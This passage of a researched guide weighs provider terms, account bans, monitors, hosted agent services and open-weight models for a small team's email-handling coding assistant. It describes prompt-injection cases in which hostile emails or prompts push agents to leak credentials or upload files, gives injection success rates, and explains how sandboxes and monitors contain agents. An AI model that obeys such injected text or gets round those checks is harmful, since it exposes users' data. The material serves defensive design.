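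By default, the approval covers only the team's own code, products and infrastructure. A product whose customers can prompt the model, such as the assistant, can't yet get relaxed filters. The monitor might qualify as a "constrained product" for defensive work, because customers can't direct it or see its raw output. The monitor would then stop less often on suspicious emails, but Anthropic would retain the mail the monitor read.

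Approved developers can still have work blocked. Anthropic (2026) told a customer by email in September that work such as ransomware development remains blocked for everyone, and offered a form for reporting false alarms on permitted work. Anthropic doesn't mention prompt injection tests in any of the tiers, and the Usage Policy still applies in full, so developers should not assume that Defense Access authorises them to test Claude's own safeguards.

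OpenAI launched a similar scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026, and it also ties broader access to a verified identity.

### Training a monitor on a large model's answers

The team could train its own small monitor instead of calling Haiku for every check. It would collect a few thousand actions from its logs, have a large model mark each one "allow" or "block", and train a classifier on the results. The classifier could run on the team's own server, so it would keep working when the team hit a rate limit and wouldn't send anyone's mail to a provider. This would save little money, since a Haiku monitor costs only a few cents per job.

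All three large providers restrict the use of their models to build competitors. The exact wording decides whether a private classifier is allowed:

| Contract | What it forbids | A private safety classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, API customers | Training competing models; under the Usage Policy, training any model on outputs without authorisation | Needs authorisation on a plain reading |
| Anthropic, subscribers | Developing competing products, "including" training any AI model; the Usage Policy applies as well | Needs authorisation on a plain reading |
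| OpenAI, business customers | Using outputs to develop competing models | Expressly allowed if the developer doesn't distribute it |
| Google, Gemini API | Developing models that compete with Google's services | Probably allowed, but not mentioned by name |

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* forbid customers to build a competing product or train competing models. Nobody would buy the team's email filter instead of Claude, so these terms alone would leave the team reasonably safe from losing access. But the Usage Policy, which also binds API customers, lists "Use outputs to train an AI model" as needing prior authorisation. It gives scraping and distillation as examples and does not limit the rule to competitors.

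Labelling the examples by hand may not solve this, because the monitor has to learn from the assistant's tool calls, which are also Claude's outputs. Anthropic may have meant to stop only large-scale copying, and it would gain little by pursuing a two-person company for building a yes-or-no filter, but the team would still be relying on Anthropic's restraint.

Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) are also unclear about whether developers may train a model that doesn't compete with anything, because they ban competing products "including" the training of any AI model.

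OpenAI is much clearer. Its *Business terms* let customers use outputs to develop models "primarily intended to categorize, classify, or organize data", provided they don't distribute the models. A monitor that answers "allow" or "block" fits that description. OpenAI's Services Agreement also bans competing models "except for a Permitted Exception", which is presumably the same exception. The team should check the definition in its own contract.

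The condition on distribution makes the classifier harder to audit. The permission covers the classifier only while the team keeps it on its own server. If the team publishes it so that customers can inspect and test it, the team has to argue that the published model doesn't compete with OpenAI's. The team could instead publish its test results and let an auditor try the classifier on the server.

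Anthropic's technical filters are narrower than its Usage Policy. On Fable 5 and 5.1, they screen for distillation, including attempts to extract summaries of the model's thinking, and for a few kinds of work on frontier models, such as designing AI chips. *Anthropic запретила Opus 5.5 помогать в разработке LLM* (Darth Sahara, 2026) reports that Opus 5.5 passes requests about developing language models to the weaker Opus 5. Training a small email classifier is unlikely to trigger these filters, but asking for thousands of verdicts with full reasoning might. Anthropic charges for requests that its distillation filter stops, even if the model hasn't produced any output.

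Without authorisation, the team can still put examples of good and bad actions in Haiku's instructions, because this doesn't train a model. It can also write fixed rules for the riskiest actions, such as holding every email to a new address. If the team wants to train its own classifier, OpenAI's terms make outputs from OpenAI models the safest training examples. The team would have to run the assistant on an OpenAI model to produce them, because the existing logs contain Claude's outputs.

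### One key for many customers

All the team's customers share its Anthropic account. If one of them uses the assistant to write phishing emails, Anthropic may see only that the requests came from the team's key. If each customer has a 1% chance per year of doing something that gets the account banned, a team with 20 customers has an 18% chance each year of a ban that cuts off everyone. With 200 customers, the chance is 87%.

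The user profiles that Anthropic introduced on 20 October 2026 are meant to prevent this. They work as follows:

1. When a customer signs up, the team registers a profile and receives an ID.
2. The harness attaches that ID to every request it makes for the customer.
3. If Anthropic finds misuse, it can restrict or ban that profile and leave the rest of the account alone.
4. The team finds the restriction in the profile's `enforcement_status` field and stops the customer's jobs.

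Anthropic can also send an automatic notice when a restriction begins or ends, but developers have to request this from an account team. A small developer without an account team can instead have its harness check the list of restricted profiles every few minutes.

Profiles make an account-wide ban less likely but don't rule it out. Anthropic writes that an action "can" apply to one end customer, but it doesn't promise to spare the developer. The team also has to attach the right ID to every request, including the monitor's. Otherwise Anthropic might find a phishing email in a request with no profile attached.

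In return, the team tells Anthropic more about its customers. Anthropic's *User Profiles* has fields for a customer's country, account status and hashed email address, among other details. These fields stay empty until the developer fills them in, and Anthropic doesn't verify them. The customer's real name is optional.

Hashing an address does not fully hide it, because anyone who has the hash and knows how it was made can test guessed addresses against it. If every developer makes hashes the same way, Anthropic can also recognise a person across several products. That would help it stop a banned attacker who moves to another service, but it would also reveal which services an innocent person uses.

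Under ordinary retention, a customer profile adds only modest exposure, because Anthropic already holds 30 days of the customers' mail, including their names and addresses. A team with zero data retention exposes more, because the profile links one customer's requests and creates a record Anthropic would not otherwise have. Such a team could start with an ID, leave the optional details blank and delete the profile when the customer leaves.

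Profiles can also lead a provider to blame the wrong person. In the email example, a stranger's hidden instruction makes the assistant try to steal data, but the requests carry the user's ID. If Anthropic restricts the user's profile, the team needs its audit log to show that the instruction came from email 7. The team can't register her again under a new ID, because the Usage Policy forbids giving a banned person access through another account.

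The team might also register a profile for its own testers, so that a safety action triggered by its 300 malicious emails wouldn't affect customers. Anthropic designed profiles for end customers, so the team should ask the company before relying on this. OpenAI's API accepts a similar label, called a safety identifier, with each request.

### Notice, identity checks and appeals

If Anthropic suspects a violation, it may warn a user or slow, limit, suspend or end their access. Under the Usage Policy, running into a filter "does not by itself indicate a violation", which should reassure developers who trigger one by accident. The consumer terms let Anthropic suspend access without notice and cap its liability at the greater of six months' payments or $100. Business customers have little more protection on this point, since Anthropic may suspend their service without liability for the interruption,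 according to ConductAtlas's summary of the commercial terms.

Anthropic sometimes asks for proof of identity before it decides whether to restrict an account. Business Today's *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (2026) reports that the company requests a government ID and a live selfie in a small number of cases that show signs of fraud or abuse. A developer who has joined the Cyber Verification Program has already been through an identity check. It makes sense for other developers to have a second administrator who can respond to a request while the first is travelling.

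About 3% of appeals against Anthropic's bans succeeded between July and December 2025. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in that period, received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans, according to *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately*. Many of those accounts may have belonged to spammers and fraudsters, so the low rate doesn't prove that Anthropic ignores good arguments. But the figures don't separate paying developers from throwaway accounts, or show how long an appeal takes. A two-person company could lose its customers during a two-week wait, even if its appeal succeeded.

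OpenAI also accepts appeals, and its *Usage policies* (2025) link to a form for them. Someone OpenAI banned for reverse engineering a television could cite Gogineni's post in an appeal. Like the staff assurances about using ChatGPT plans in outside tools, the post offers weaker protection than a written rule.

### The safe harbour proposed in 2024

Researchers had asked for written protection long before these disputes. In March 2024, Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that rules against misuse also discouraged honest testing, because researchers who probed a model's weaknesses could lose their accounts or be sued. They asked AI companies to voluntarily offer a legal and a technical safe harbour. The legal one would be a promise not to sue people who tested a company's systems in good faith and followed its rules for reporting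 flaws. The technical one would protect those people from suspension, for example by letting independent bodies such as universities vet them, or by offering a fair appeal.

Anthropic has since adopted parts of the technical proposal. It verifies security researchers, reviews false alarms and accepts reports of jailbreaks in Fable 5 through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. It has also drafted a five-level scale for rating those jailbreaks, from "informational" to "critical". But Anthropic decides who counts as a legitimate researcher, and it may withdraw that status at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. It doesn't promise, in either the Usage Policy or the verification programme, that developers won't lose their accounts for testing in good faith.

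The two-person team lacks protection against suspension, which matters more to it than a promise not to sue. Anthropic has little reason to sue a small customer over a few hundred test emails, but an automated ban could shut down the product the team was trying to make safer. Under a modest version of the 2024 proposal, developers could register a test's dates, workspace and purpose in advance, and a person would review any flag the test raised before Anthropic suspended the account.

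## Is a hosted agent service or an open-weight model a better route?

So far the two-person team has rented a model and built the rest of its assistant itself. It could also rent the harness and sandbox through a hosted agent service, or replace the rented model with an open-weight one, whose parameters anyone can download and run. A hosted service would make the team more dependent on a provider than an open-weight model would, but it could still be safer, because the provider may be better than the team at containing an agent.

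### The three parts of Managed Agents

Anthropic launched Claude Managed Agents in April 2026. It consists of a harness, a sandbox and a session (the log of everything that has happened in a task). According to Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview*, the service is in beta and every API account has access, so the team wouldn't need an enterprise contract.

The original layout, with all three parts in one container, caused problems besides exposed credentials. If the container failed, the session was lost. When a session froze, engineers couldn't tell from outside whether the cause was a bug in the harness, a dropped network packet or a dead container. To find out, they had to open a command line in the container, which often held a customer's data.

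Anthropic then separated the parts so that one could fail without causing the others to fail. The harness now calls the sandbox like any other tool, sending a name and an input and getting text back. If the sandbox fails, the harness passes the error to Claude, which can try again in a new sandbox. Sessions also start faster because they no longer wait for a container they may never use. The median wait for the first piece of Claude's answer fell by about 60%.

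The separation also keeps credentials away from the code Claude writes. For outside services, a proxy adds the credential from a vault. For a code repository, Anthropic uses the access token to copy the repository into the sandbox and sets up Git there, so Claude can fetch and push changes without handling the token.

The proxy's protection covers only MCP tools and "supported API calls" (Pogorelec, 2026, *Self-hosted Claude Managed Agents keeps agent credentials in your environment*). If the user's payment service isn't covered and the team puts that service's key in the sandbox, a hijacked agent can still read the key.

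### What Anthropic's own boundaries stopped and missed

Anthropic also has to contain the agents in its own products. In May 2026, Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* described three kinds of boundary:

- In the claude.ai chat service, Claude runs code on Anthropic's servers in a temporary container. The container uses gVisor, a layer that separates the program from the host's kernel.
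- Claude Code works on a developer's own machine. Its sandbox lets the agent read files but write only inside the project folder, and it blocks network connections by default.
- Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine that can see little beyond the folder the user has chosen. Credentials stay outside it.

The widely used components, such as gVisor and the software that runs the virtual machines, did not fail. The failures came from software Anthropic had written around them or from actions that the boundaries allowed.

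Claude Code, for example, used to read a project's settings before asking the user whether to trust the project, so a malicious project could run commands before the user answered. Claude Code now waits for the answer. In an internal test in February, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a harmful prompt, and Claude sent out credentials in 24 of 25 attempts. The model's defences look for instructions that conflict with what the user wants, but here the instruction came from the user. Only limits on file access and network traffic could have stopped the leak.

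An outsider found that a hijacked agent in Cowork could upload a user's files to someone else's Anthropic account. The network rules allowed this because Cowork has to reach Anthropic's servers to work. Anthropic added a proxy that accepts only the session's own token. The email assistant could have the same weakness, since a rule that lets its sandbox reach only the code host may still permit uploads to a stranger's account there. The team's credential broker should therefore reject any credential it didn't supply.

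Claude Code's users approved about 93% of permission requests. Most requests were presumably harmless, so this doesn't prove carelessness, but Anthropic found that people paid less attention as the requests piled up, which makes their approval a weaker safeguard. The sandbox reduced the number of requests by 84%. The loss of attention is a reason to have the email assistant request approval only for risky actions.

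Training the model also helps, but some attacks still succeed. On a prompt injection benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, about 0.1% of single attempts worked against Claude Opus 4.7. When attackers could adapt over 100 attempts, they succeeded 5% to 6% of the time. At the 0.1% rate, an assistant that read 1,000 hostile emails would obey about one of them.

Anthropic learned of several of these flaws from outsiders. A proxy written by two people probably has similar mistakes, and far fewer people will look for them. This favours a hosted service, or at least widely used components. Anthropic has published the code for Claude Code's sandbox, which the team could inspect and reuse.

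### Moving the assistant to Managed Agents

The main benefit of a hosted service for a small team is having less to maintain. ClawBeat's *Why We Handed Our Agent’s Infrastructure to Anthropic* (2026) describes how a small team at the company Every had run dozens of OpenClaw agents on rented virtual machines. The agents crashed, their login tokens expired and someone had to fix them by hand. Every moved to Anthropic's Managed Agents so that its staff could work on the agent itself. Trilogy AI's *The Plumbing Wars* estimates that the service replaces months of infrastructure work.

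However, the team still has to configure the service. MintMCP's *Claude Managed Agents* (2026) reports that hosted sandboxes allow unrestricted outgoing connections by default, and that the full set of eight built-in tools runs without asking for approval. MintMCP sells a product for controlling such agents, so it has a reason to stress these defaults, but a developer can easily check them. For the email assistant, the team could:

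1. Limit the sandbox's network access to the code host and the package registry.
2. Define the mail tool as a custom tool that the team's own program runs, so that the program can hold a suspicious email for the monitor or the user.
3. Open a new session for each task and attach no memory to it.
4. Download the full event history when the task ends, save it in the team's log and delete the session.

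This gives the assistant reasonable isolation and little memory. But while a task runs, Anthropic holds the conversation, the sandbox's state and any output files, and it keeps the transcript if step four fails.

The service adds little to the bill. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches managed infrastructure for autonomous AI agents* gives the launch price as ordinary token rates plus $0.08 per session hour. If the 40-turn job takes ten minutes, the session fee adds just over a cent to its $1.21 cost. For 20 customers who each run one job a day, or 600 jobs a month, the fee adds $8 a month.

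With a hosted service, the team gives up more in portability and inspection. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* explains that a harness needs tuning for a particular model, because features such as compaction and caching work differently on Claude than elsewhere. An agent built around that harness won't move easily to another company's model. The Decoder notes Anthropic's warning that the service may behave differently from one release to the next, so an auditor's findings from March may not apply to the harness in use by June.

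An outside auditor of a hosted agent service can read the session log and test the sandbox from inside, but can't read the harness or examine the servers that run it. Pluto Security's *Inside Claude Managed Agents* supports Anthropic's account that vault credentials never enter the sandbox. Outside descriptions like this are useful, but a customer still has to trust that Anthropic runs the service the same way for everyone.

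### OpenAI's version has a public harness

OpenAI launched a similar service, the Agents API, on 10 September. *Introducing the Agents API* (OpenAI, 2026) describes it as the Codex harness, which OpenAI manages for developers. The harness can divide work among several agents and keep long sessions going. *OpenAI推出Agents API公测版，将Codex底层基础设施向开发者开放*, by 鲍, reports that developers can use OpenAI's sandboxes or those of partners such as Cloudflare, Modal and Vercel. The API is in public beta for all developers, who pay for tokens and tool calls but pay no separate fee for the API.

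OpenAI's hosted agent service has one clear advantage for an auditor because OpenAI built it on the open-source Codex harness. She can read how it calls the model, coordinates tools and manages a long conversation. With Claude Code or Managed Agents, she would have to guess at much of this from the agent's behaviour. She still can't confirm that OpenAI's servers run exactly the public code, but if a customer is worried about that, the team can run the public harness itself.

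OpenAI's service also automatically summarizes long conversations, and the summaries may leave out information. The team would have to check that it can still retrieve the earlier messages.

Early customers reported large improvements. 鲍 writes that Hypha reduced failed agent responses by 86% by separating its harness from its sandbox, much as Anthropic had done, and that SafetyKit cut the cost of reviewing a case by 60%. But product launches usually feature satisfied customers, and these figures measure reliability and cost, not how well the service contains a hijacked agent.

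### Running more of the service oneself

Anthropic lets customers take back some of the work. Cornelißen (2026), in *Claude Managed Agents jetzt im eigenen Netz*, distinguishes three arrangements:

| Arrangement | Who runs the sandbox | Who runs the harness and keeps the log | Who can get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Anthropic | Anthropic | Any API account |
| Self-hosted sandboxes, since May | The customer | Anthropic | API customers, in beta |
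| Self-hosted Managed Agents, since 12 November | The customer | The customer | Customers with an Anthropic account team, in private beta |

In the middle arrangement, a program on the team's machine collects tool calls from Anthropic's queue, runs them and sends back the results. The user's repository can stay on that machine, but Anthropic receives every file the agent reads and the output of every command. Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes* tells developers to keep their Claude API key off the machine because the agent's commands could read it there. The team also becomes responsible for isolation again, and avoiding that work was one of the main reasons to rent a service.

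The full self-hosted version moves the log and credentials to the customer too. Anthropic's *Operate Claude Managed Agents inside your security perimeter* (2026) says customers choose where to send model requests, including to Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The model still runs outside the customer's network. Vonk's *Self-hosted Managed Agents* (2026) calls this arrangement a different kind of lock-in, in which the customer manages the agent but the model still comes from one vendor. Vonk read the documentation but hasn't used the beta.

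Vonk found two details that matter for an audit record. If the requests go to Anthropic, they carry identifiers for the session, agent and environment, which the customer can't turn off. These identifiers contain no names or message text. If a safety filter declines a request, the server by default lets another Claude model answer and reports the switch only in the session history. The team can turn off this fallback.

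For two people, the workload would be a bigger problem than these details. Cornelißen writes that the customer has to secure and update a server, a PostgreSQL database and the machines that run the agent's commands. Customers who don't trust one another need separate installations, so a team serving 20 businesses might have to run 20 of them. The self-hosted version lacks scheduled jobs and the Files API, and existing agents don't transfer to it. In *What self-hosted Claude Managed Agents means for you*, Owen (2026) cites a report in The New Stack that operators get eight hours to act if Anthropic flags a safety risk in the software. A company with staff on call can meet that deadline more easily than two people who may both be asleep when the notice arrives.

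### An ecosystem, or a safer way to stay with Claude?

Katelyn Lesse and Angela Jiang, who lead Anthropic's developer platform, say they want to build an open ecosystem. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Anthropic’s Katelyn Lesse & Angela Jiang*, Lesse says Anthropic isn't "precious" about whose infrastructure runs an agent and cites the self-hosted sandboxes as evidence. Jiang compares AI to electricity, which became useful because everyone could connect to it through common standards. Anthropic has also shared standards such as MCP with other companies. Lesse and Jiang describe a customer whose Claude agents work with agents built on other models.

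*When the model company builds the factory*, a more critical article on the developer site DEV, points out that Anthropic launched Managed Agents four days after it stopped covering OpenClaw under Claude subscriptions. It concludes that the company that sells the model has decided to sell the agent platform as well. Featherless, which hosts open models and so competes with Anthropic, objects that a few companies control both the leading models and the leading agent platforms.

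The objection is strongest when the safer choice also earns Anthropic more money. Anthropic knows more than any outsider about how Claude agents fail, and it sells a service that uses that knowledge. A developer who wants the safest setup therefore has a reason to buy more from Anthropic, even if nobody intended to lock them in. Anthropic's openness also doesn't extend to the choice of model. According to Sequoia Capital, Lesse and Jiang stay closed only on model routing, which would let a harness choose among different companies' models. They argue that a harness works best when its makers tune it to one model family.

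The critics' case on price is weaker for the hosted service than for subscriptions. Anthropic charges the same token rates whether a developer uses Managed Agents or his own harness, and adds a small hourly fee for Managed Agents. A careful developer who builds his own sandbox has more work to do but doesn't pay extra. Anthropic has also published what went wrong in its products, which helps people who never buy the hosted service.

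Jiang accepts that some developers will want their own harness, especially in law and finance, where the checks between the model's answer and the next action matter most. The email assistant needs a similar check before it sends mail, but the team can keep that check in its own program even if Anthropic runs everything else.

### What a provider-neutral layer can do

A team that wants the option to change models can run its own layer between the application and the provider. OGX, an open-source project formerly called Llama Stack, is one such layer. It offers the same kind of interface as OpenAI's Responses API and passes requests to whichever model the operator has chosen. The application keeps its code and access rules when the model changes. If a provider banned the team's account, the team could point the layer at another provider.

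Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, use OGX to solve a particular problem: a service with many customers may show one customer's documents to another. Search systems rank documents by how well they match a question, and a stranger's document may match best. Arceo and Narsing therefore add a permission test. For a user u and a question q, the system may return a document d only if

relevance(q, d) > θ and P(u, d) = permit

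where θ is the minimum relevance and P is the access policy. OGX enforces this in three steps. It labels each document with its owner when someone adds it, checks the user's permission before searching and filters the results before the model sees them. Because the model receives only permitted text, all the customers can share one model.

OGX can also run the agent loop on the server. If the loop ran on the customer's side, a compromised program there could skip the permission check and query the documents directly.

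Arceo and Narsing tested the design with three invented departments that had 100 documents each. Without the permission test, 98% to 100% of attempts to find another department's documents succeeded, but none did with it. They also tried 90 prompts containing injected instructions. Without the test, 62% to 80% of these retrieved another department's data, compared with none when the test was used.

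The check added about 19 milliseconds to each search, which a user wouldn't notice beside the several seconds the model takes. Running the loop on the server added about three seconds per request. One simple database could apply the filter only after searching. The data stayed safe, but the share of relevant passages among the first five results fell from 100% in a collection of 100 passages to 0.2% in one of 50,000. Arceo and Narsing recommend databases that filter during the search.

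The test measured whether one customer's data reached another, so these results don't show that OGX resists prompt injection in general. In the email example, an agent following the hidden instruction would request the user's own settings file. She is allowed to read that file, so the access policy would let the request through. The harness would still need to stop the agent from emailing the file out.

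The team may not need OGX's main protection. Arceo and Narsing consider the design unnecessary for a service that has a single customer or already gives each customer separate infrastructure. If each user's assistant runs in its own container with its own storage, there is no shared search index that could leak data between users.

A shared interface also doesn't make models interchangeable. Another model may choose different tools, resist injections less well or need the prompt arranged differently to get a caching discount. It also can't use Claude's encrypted reasoning. The team would have to test the new model on its 300 malicious emails before sending it any customer's mail.

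### Is an open-weight model good enough?

The OGX experiments don't settle this, because Arceo and Narsing used GPT-4o mini, a small closed model, and a Llama model with one billion parameters, both far weaker than current models. A more recent hint comes from an August headline in 鲍's outlet, 华尔街见闻, which placed an experimental model from DeepSeek, a Chinese lab that has released the weights of many of its models, close to Claude Opus 4.8 at agent work involving images. Anthropic had released the stronger Fable 5 two months earlier, which suggests a gap of months, although a headline about image tasks is weak evidence of how well a model fixes bugs.

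Resistance to prompt injection matters at least as much, and a model's general ability doesn't reliably predict it. Gray Swan's result for Opus 4.7 applies to a model that Anthropic had trained to recognise these attacks, and a developer can't assume that an open-weight model with similar coding skills has had similar training. Closed models aren't reliably safe either, as the Varonis phishing test of OpenClaw showed. The team should test each candidate model on the same emails, count the unsafe tool calls, and then repeat the test with attackers who can rewrite their emails after each failure.

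Running a large open-weight model is expensive for a small number of customers. If it needs eight data-centre graphics processors (GPUs) at $2 an hour each, keeping them on all month costs $11,520, or $19.20 for each of the team's 600 jobs. The same 600 jobs cost $726 on Opus 5.5 with caching. The team would need about 9,500 jobs a month to break even, and the GPUs would have to be fast enough to handle them.

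A smaller model that fits on one such GPU costs $1,440 a month, or $2.40 per job. If the team runs it for only eight hours a day, 22 working days a month, it costs $352 a month, or 59 cents per job. That is less than half the cost of using Opus, but the assistant would be unavailable at night and might fix fewer bugs.

The team could instead pay a company by the token to host an open-weight model. The 40-turn job sends 1.96 million input tokens. At 60 cents per million with no caching discount, the hosted model would cost about as much as Opus 5.5 with caching, even though Opus's list price is nearly seven times higher. Claude Haiku 5.5 would process the same input for about 20 cents without caching. An open-weight model therefore has to be very cheap, or come with a good caching discount, before cost alone justifies switching.

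### The rules and the safeguards leave together

If the team runs an open-weight model on its own machines, no provider can ban its account, store its customers' mail or limit its requests per minute. The team can read whatever reasoning the model writes. It can keep the same weights for years, record a hash of the file and repeat an old task under nearly the same conditions. It can also test whether the model will try to break out of the sandbox, a test that Anthropic's filters would block. The model's licence still applies, but nobody enforces it by inspecting prompts.

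Using an open-weight model also removes protections the team may not have noticed. The provider's filter that would block the team's sandbox test also blocks a customer who asks the assistant to write malware. Without a provider's filters, monitoring and bans, the team has to screen requests, watch for stolen credentials and investigate abusive customers itself. It also has to decide when to replace a model whose weaknesses have become well known.

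A team that rents an open-weight model from a host gives up part of this freedom, because the host sets its own terms and prices and keeps its own records. But the team can move to another host and keep the same model, which it can't do if Anthropic withdraws Claude.

The team can use different models for different tasks. If it splits mail reading from code editing, a small open-weight model on the team's own machine could read the mail and pass Claude only the fixed form describing the bug. Most of the user's mail would then never reach Anthropic. The harness should accept only expected values in the form, such as a page address and an error code. A local model could also be the monitor during a provider's outage, if it performs well on the test emails.

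For the main agent, a hosted service is the better choice if neither developer has time to maintain a sandbox and the customers accept that Anthropic or OpenAI stores their sessions. A team that can maintain a sandbox does better with an API key and widely used container software, because it keeps control of the log and the harness at almost the same price. An open-weight model makes the most sense when customers won't let their data leave the team's machines, or when the volume is high enough to keep the hardware busy.

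The table compares the routes for 600 jobs a month, using Opus 5.5 with caching for the API and the hosted service. It leaves out monitors and the team's time.

| Route | Sandboxed | Stateless | Auditable | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subscription login | Yes, if the user runs the agent in a container | The agent can be, but the plan offers no zero data retention | Logs are available, but Claude Code's loop is closed | A flat fee for the subscriber's own work; the team can't use it to serve customers |
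| API key with own sandbox | As strong as the team makes it | The agent can be; zero retention depends on the provider, model and contract | The team can open its whole harness and keep full logs, but not the model's raw reasoning | About $726, plus a server |
| Hosted service (Managed Agents) | Anthropic maintains it; the team must restrict the network | A new session can start without memory, but Anthropic keeps the transcript until the team deletes it | Full event history, closed harness | About $734 |
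| Open-weight model on rented GPUs | As strong as the team makes it | The team controls the agent's memory and all storage | Code, weights and reasoning are all open to inspection | $352 to $1,440 for a small model, about $11,520 for a large one |
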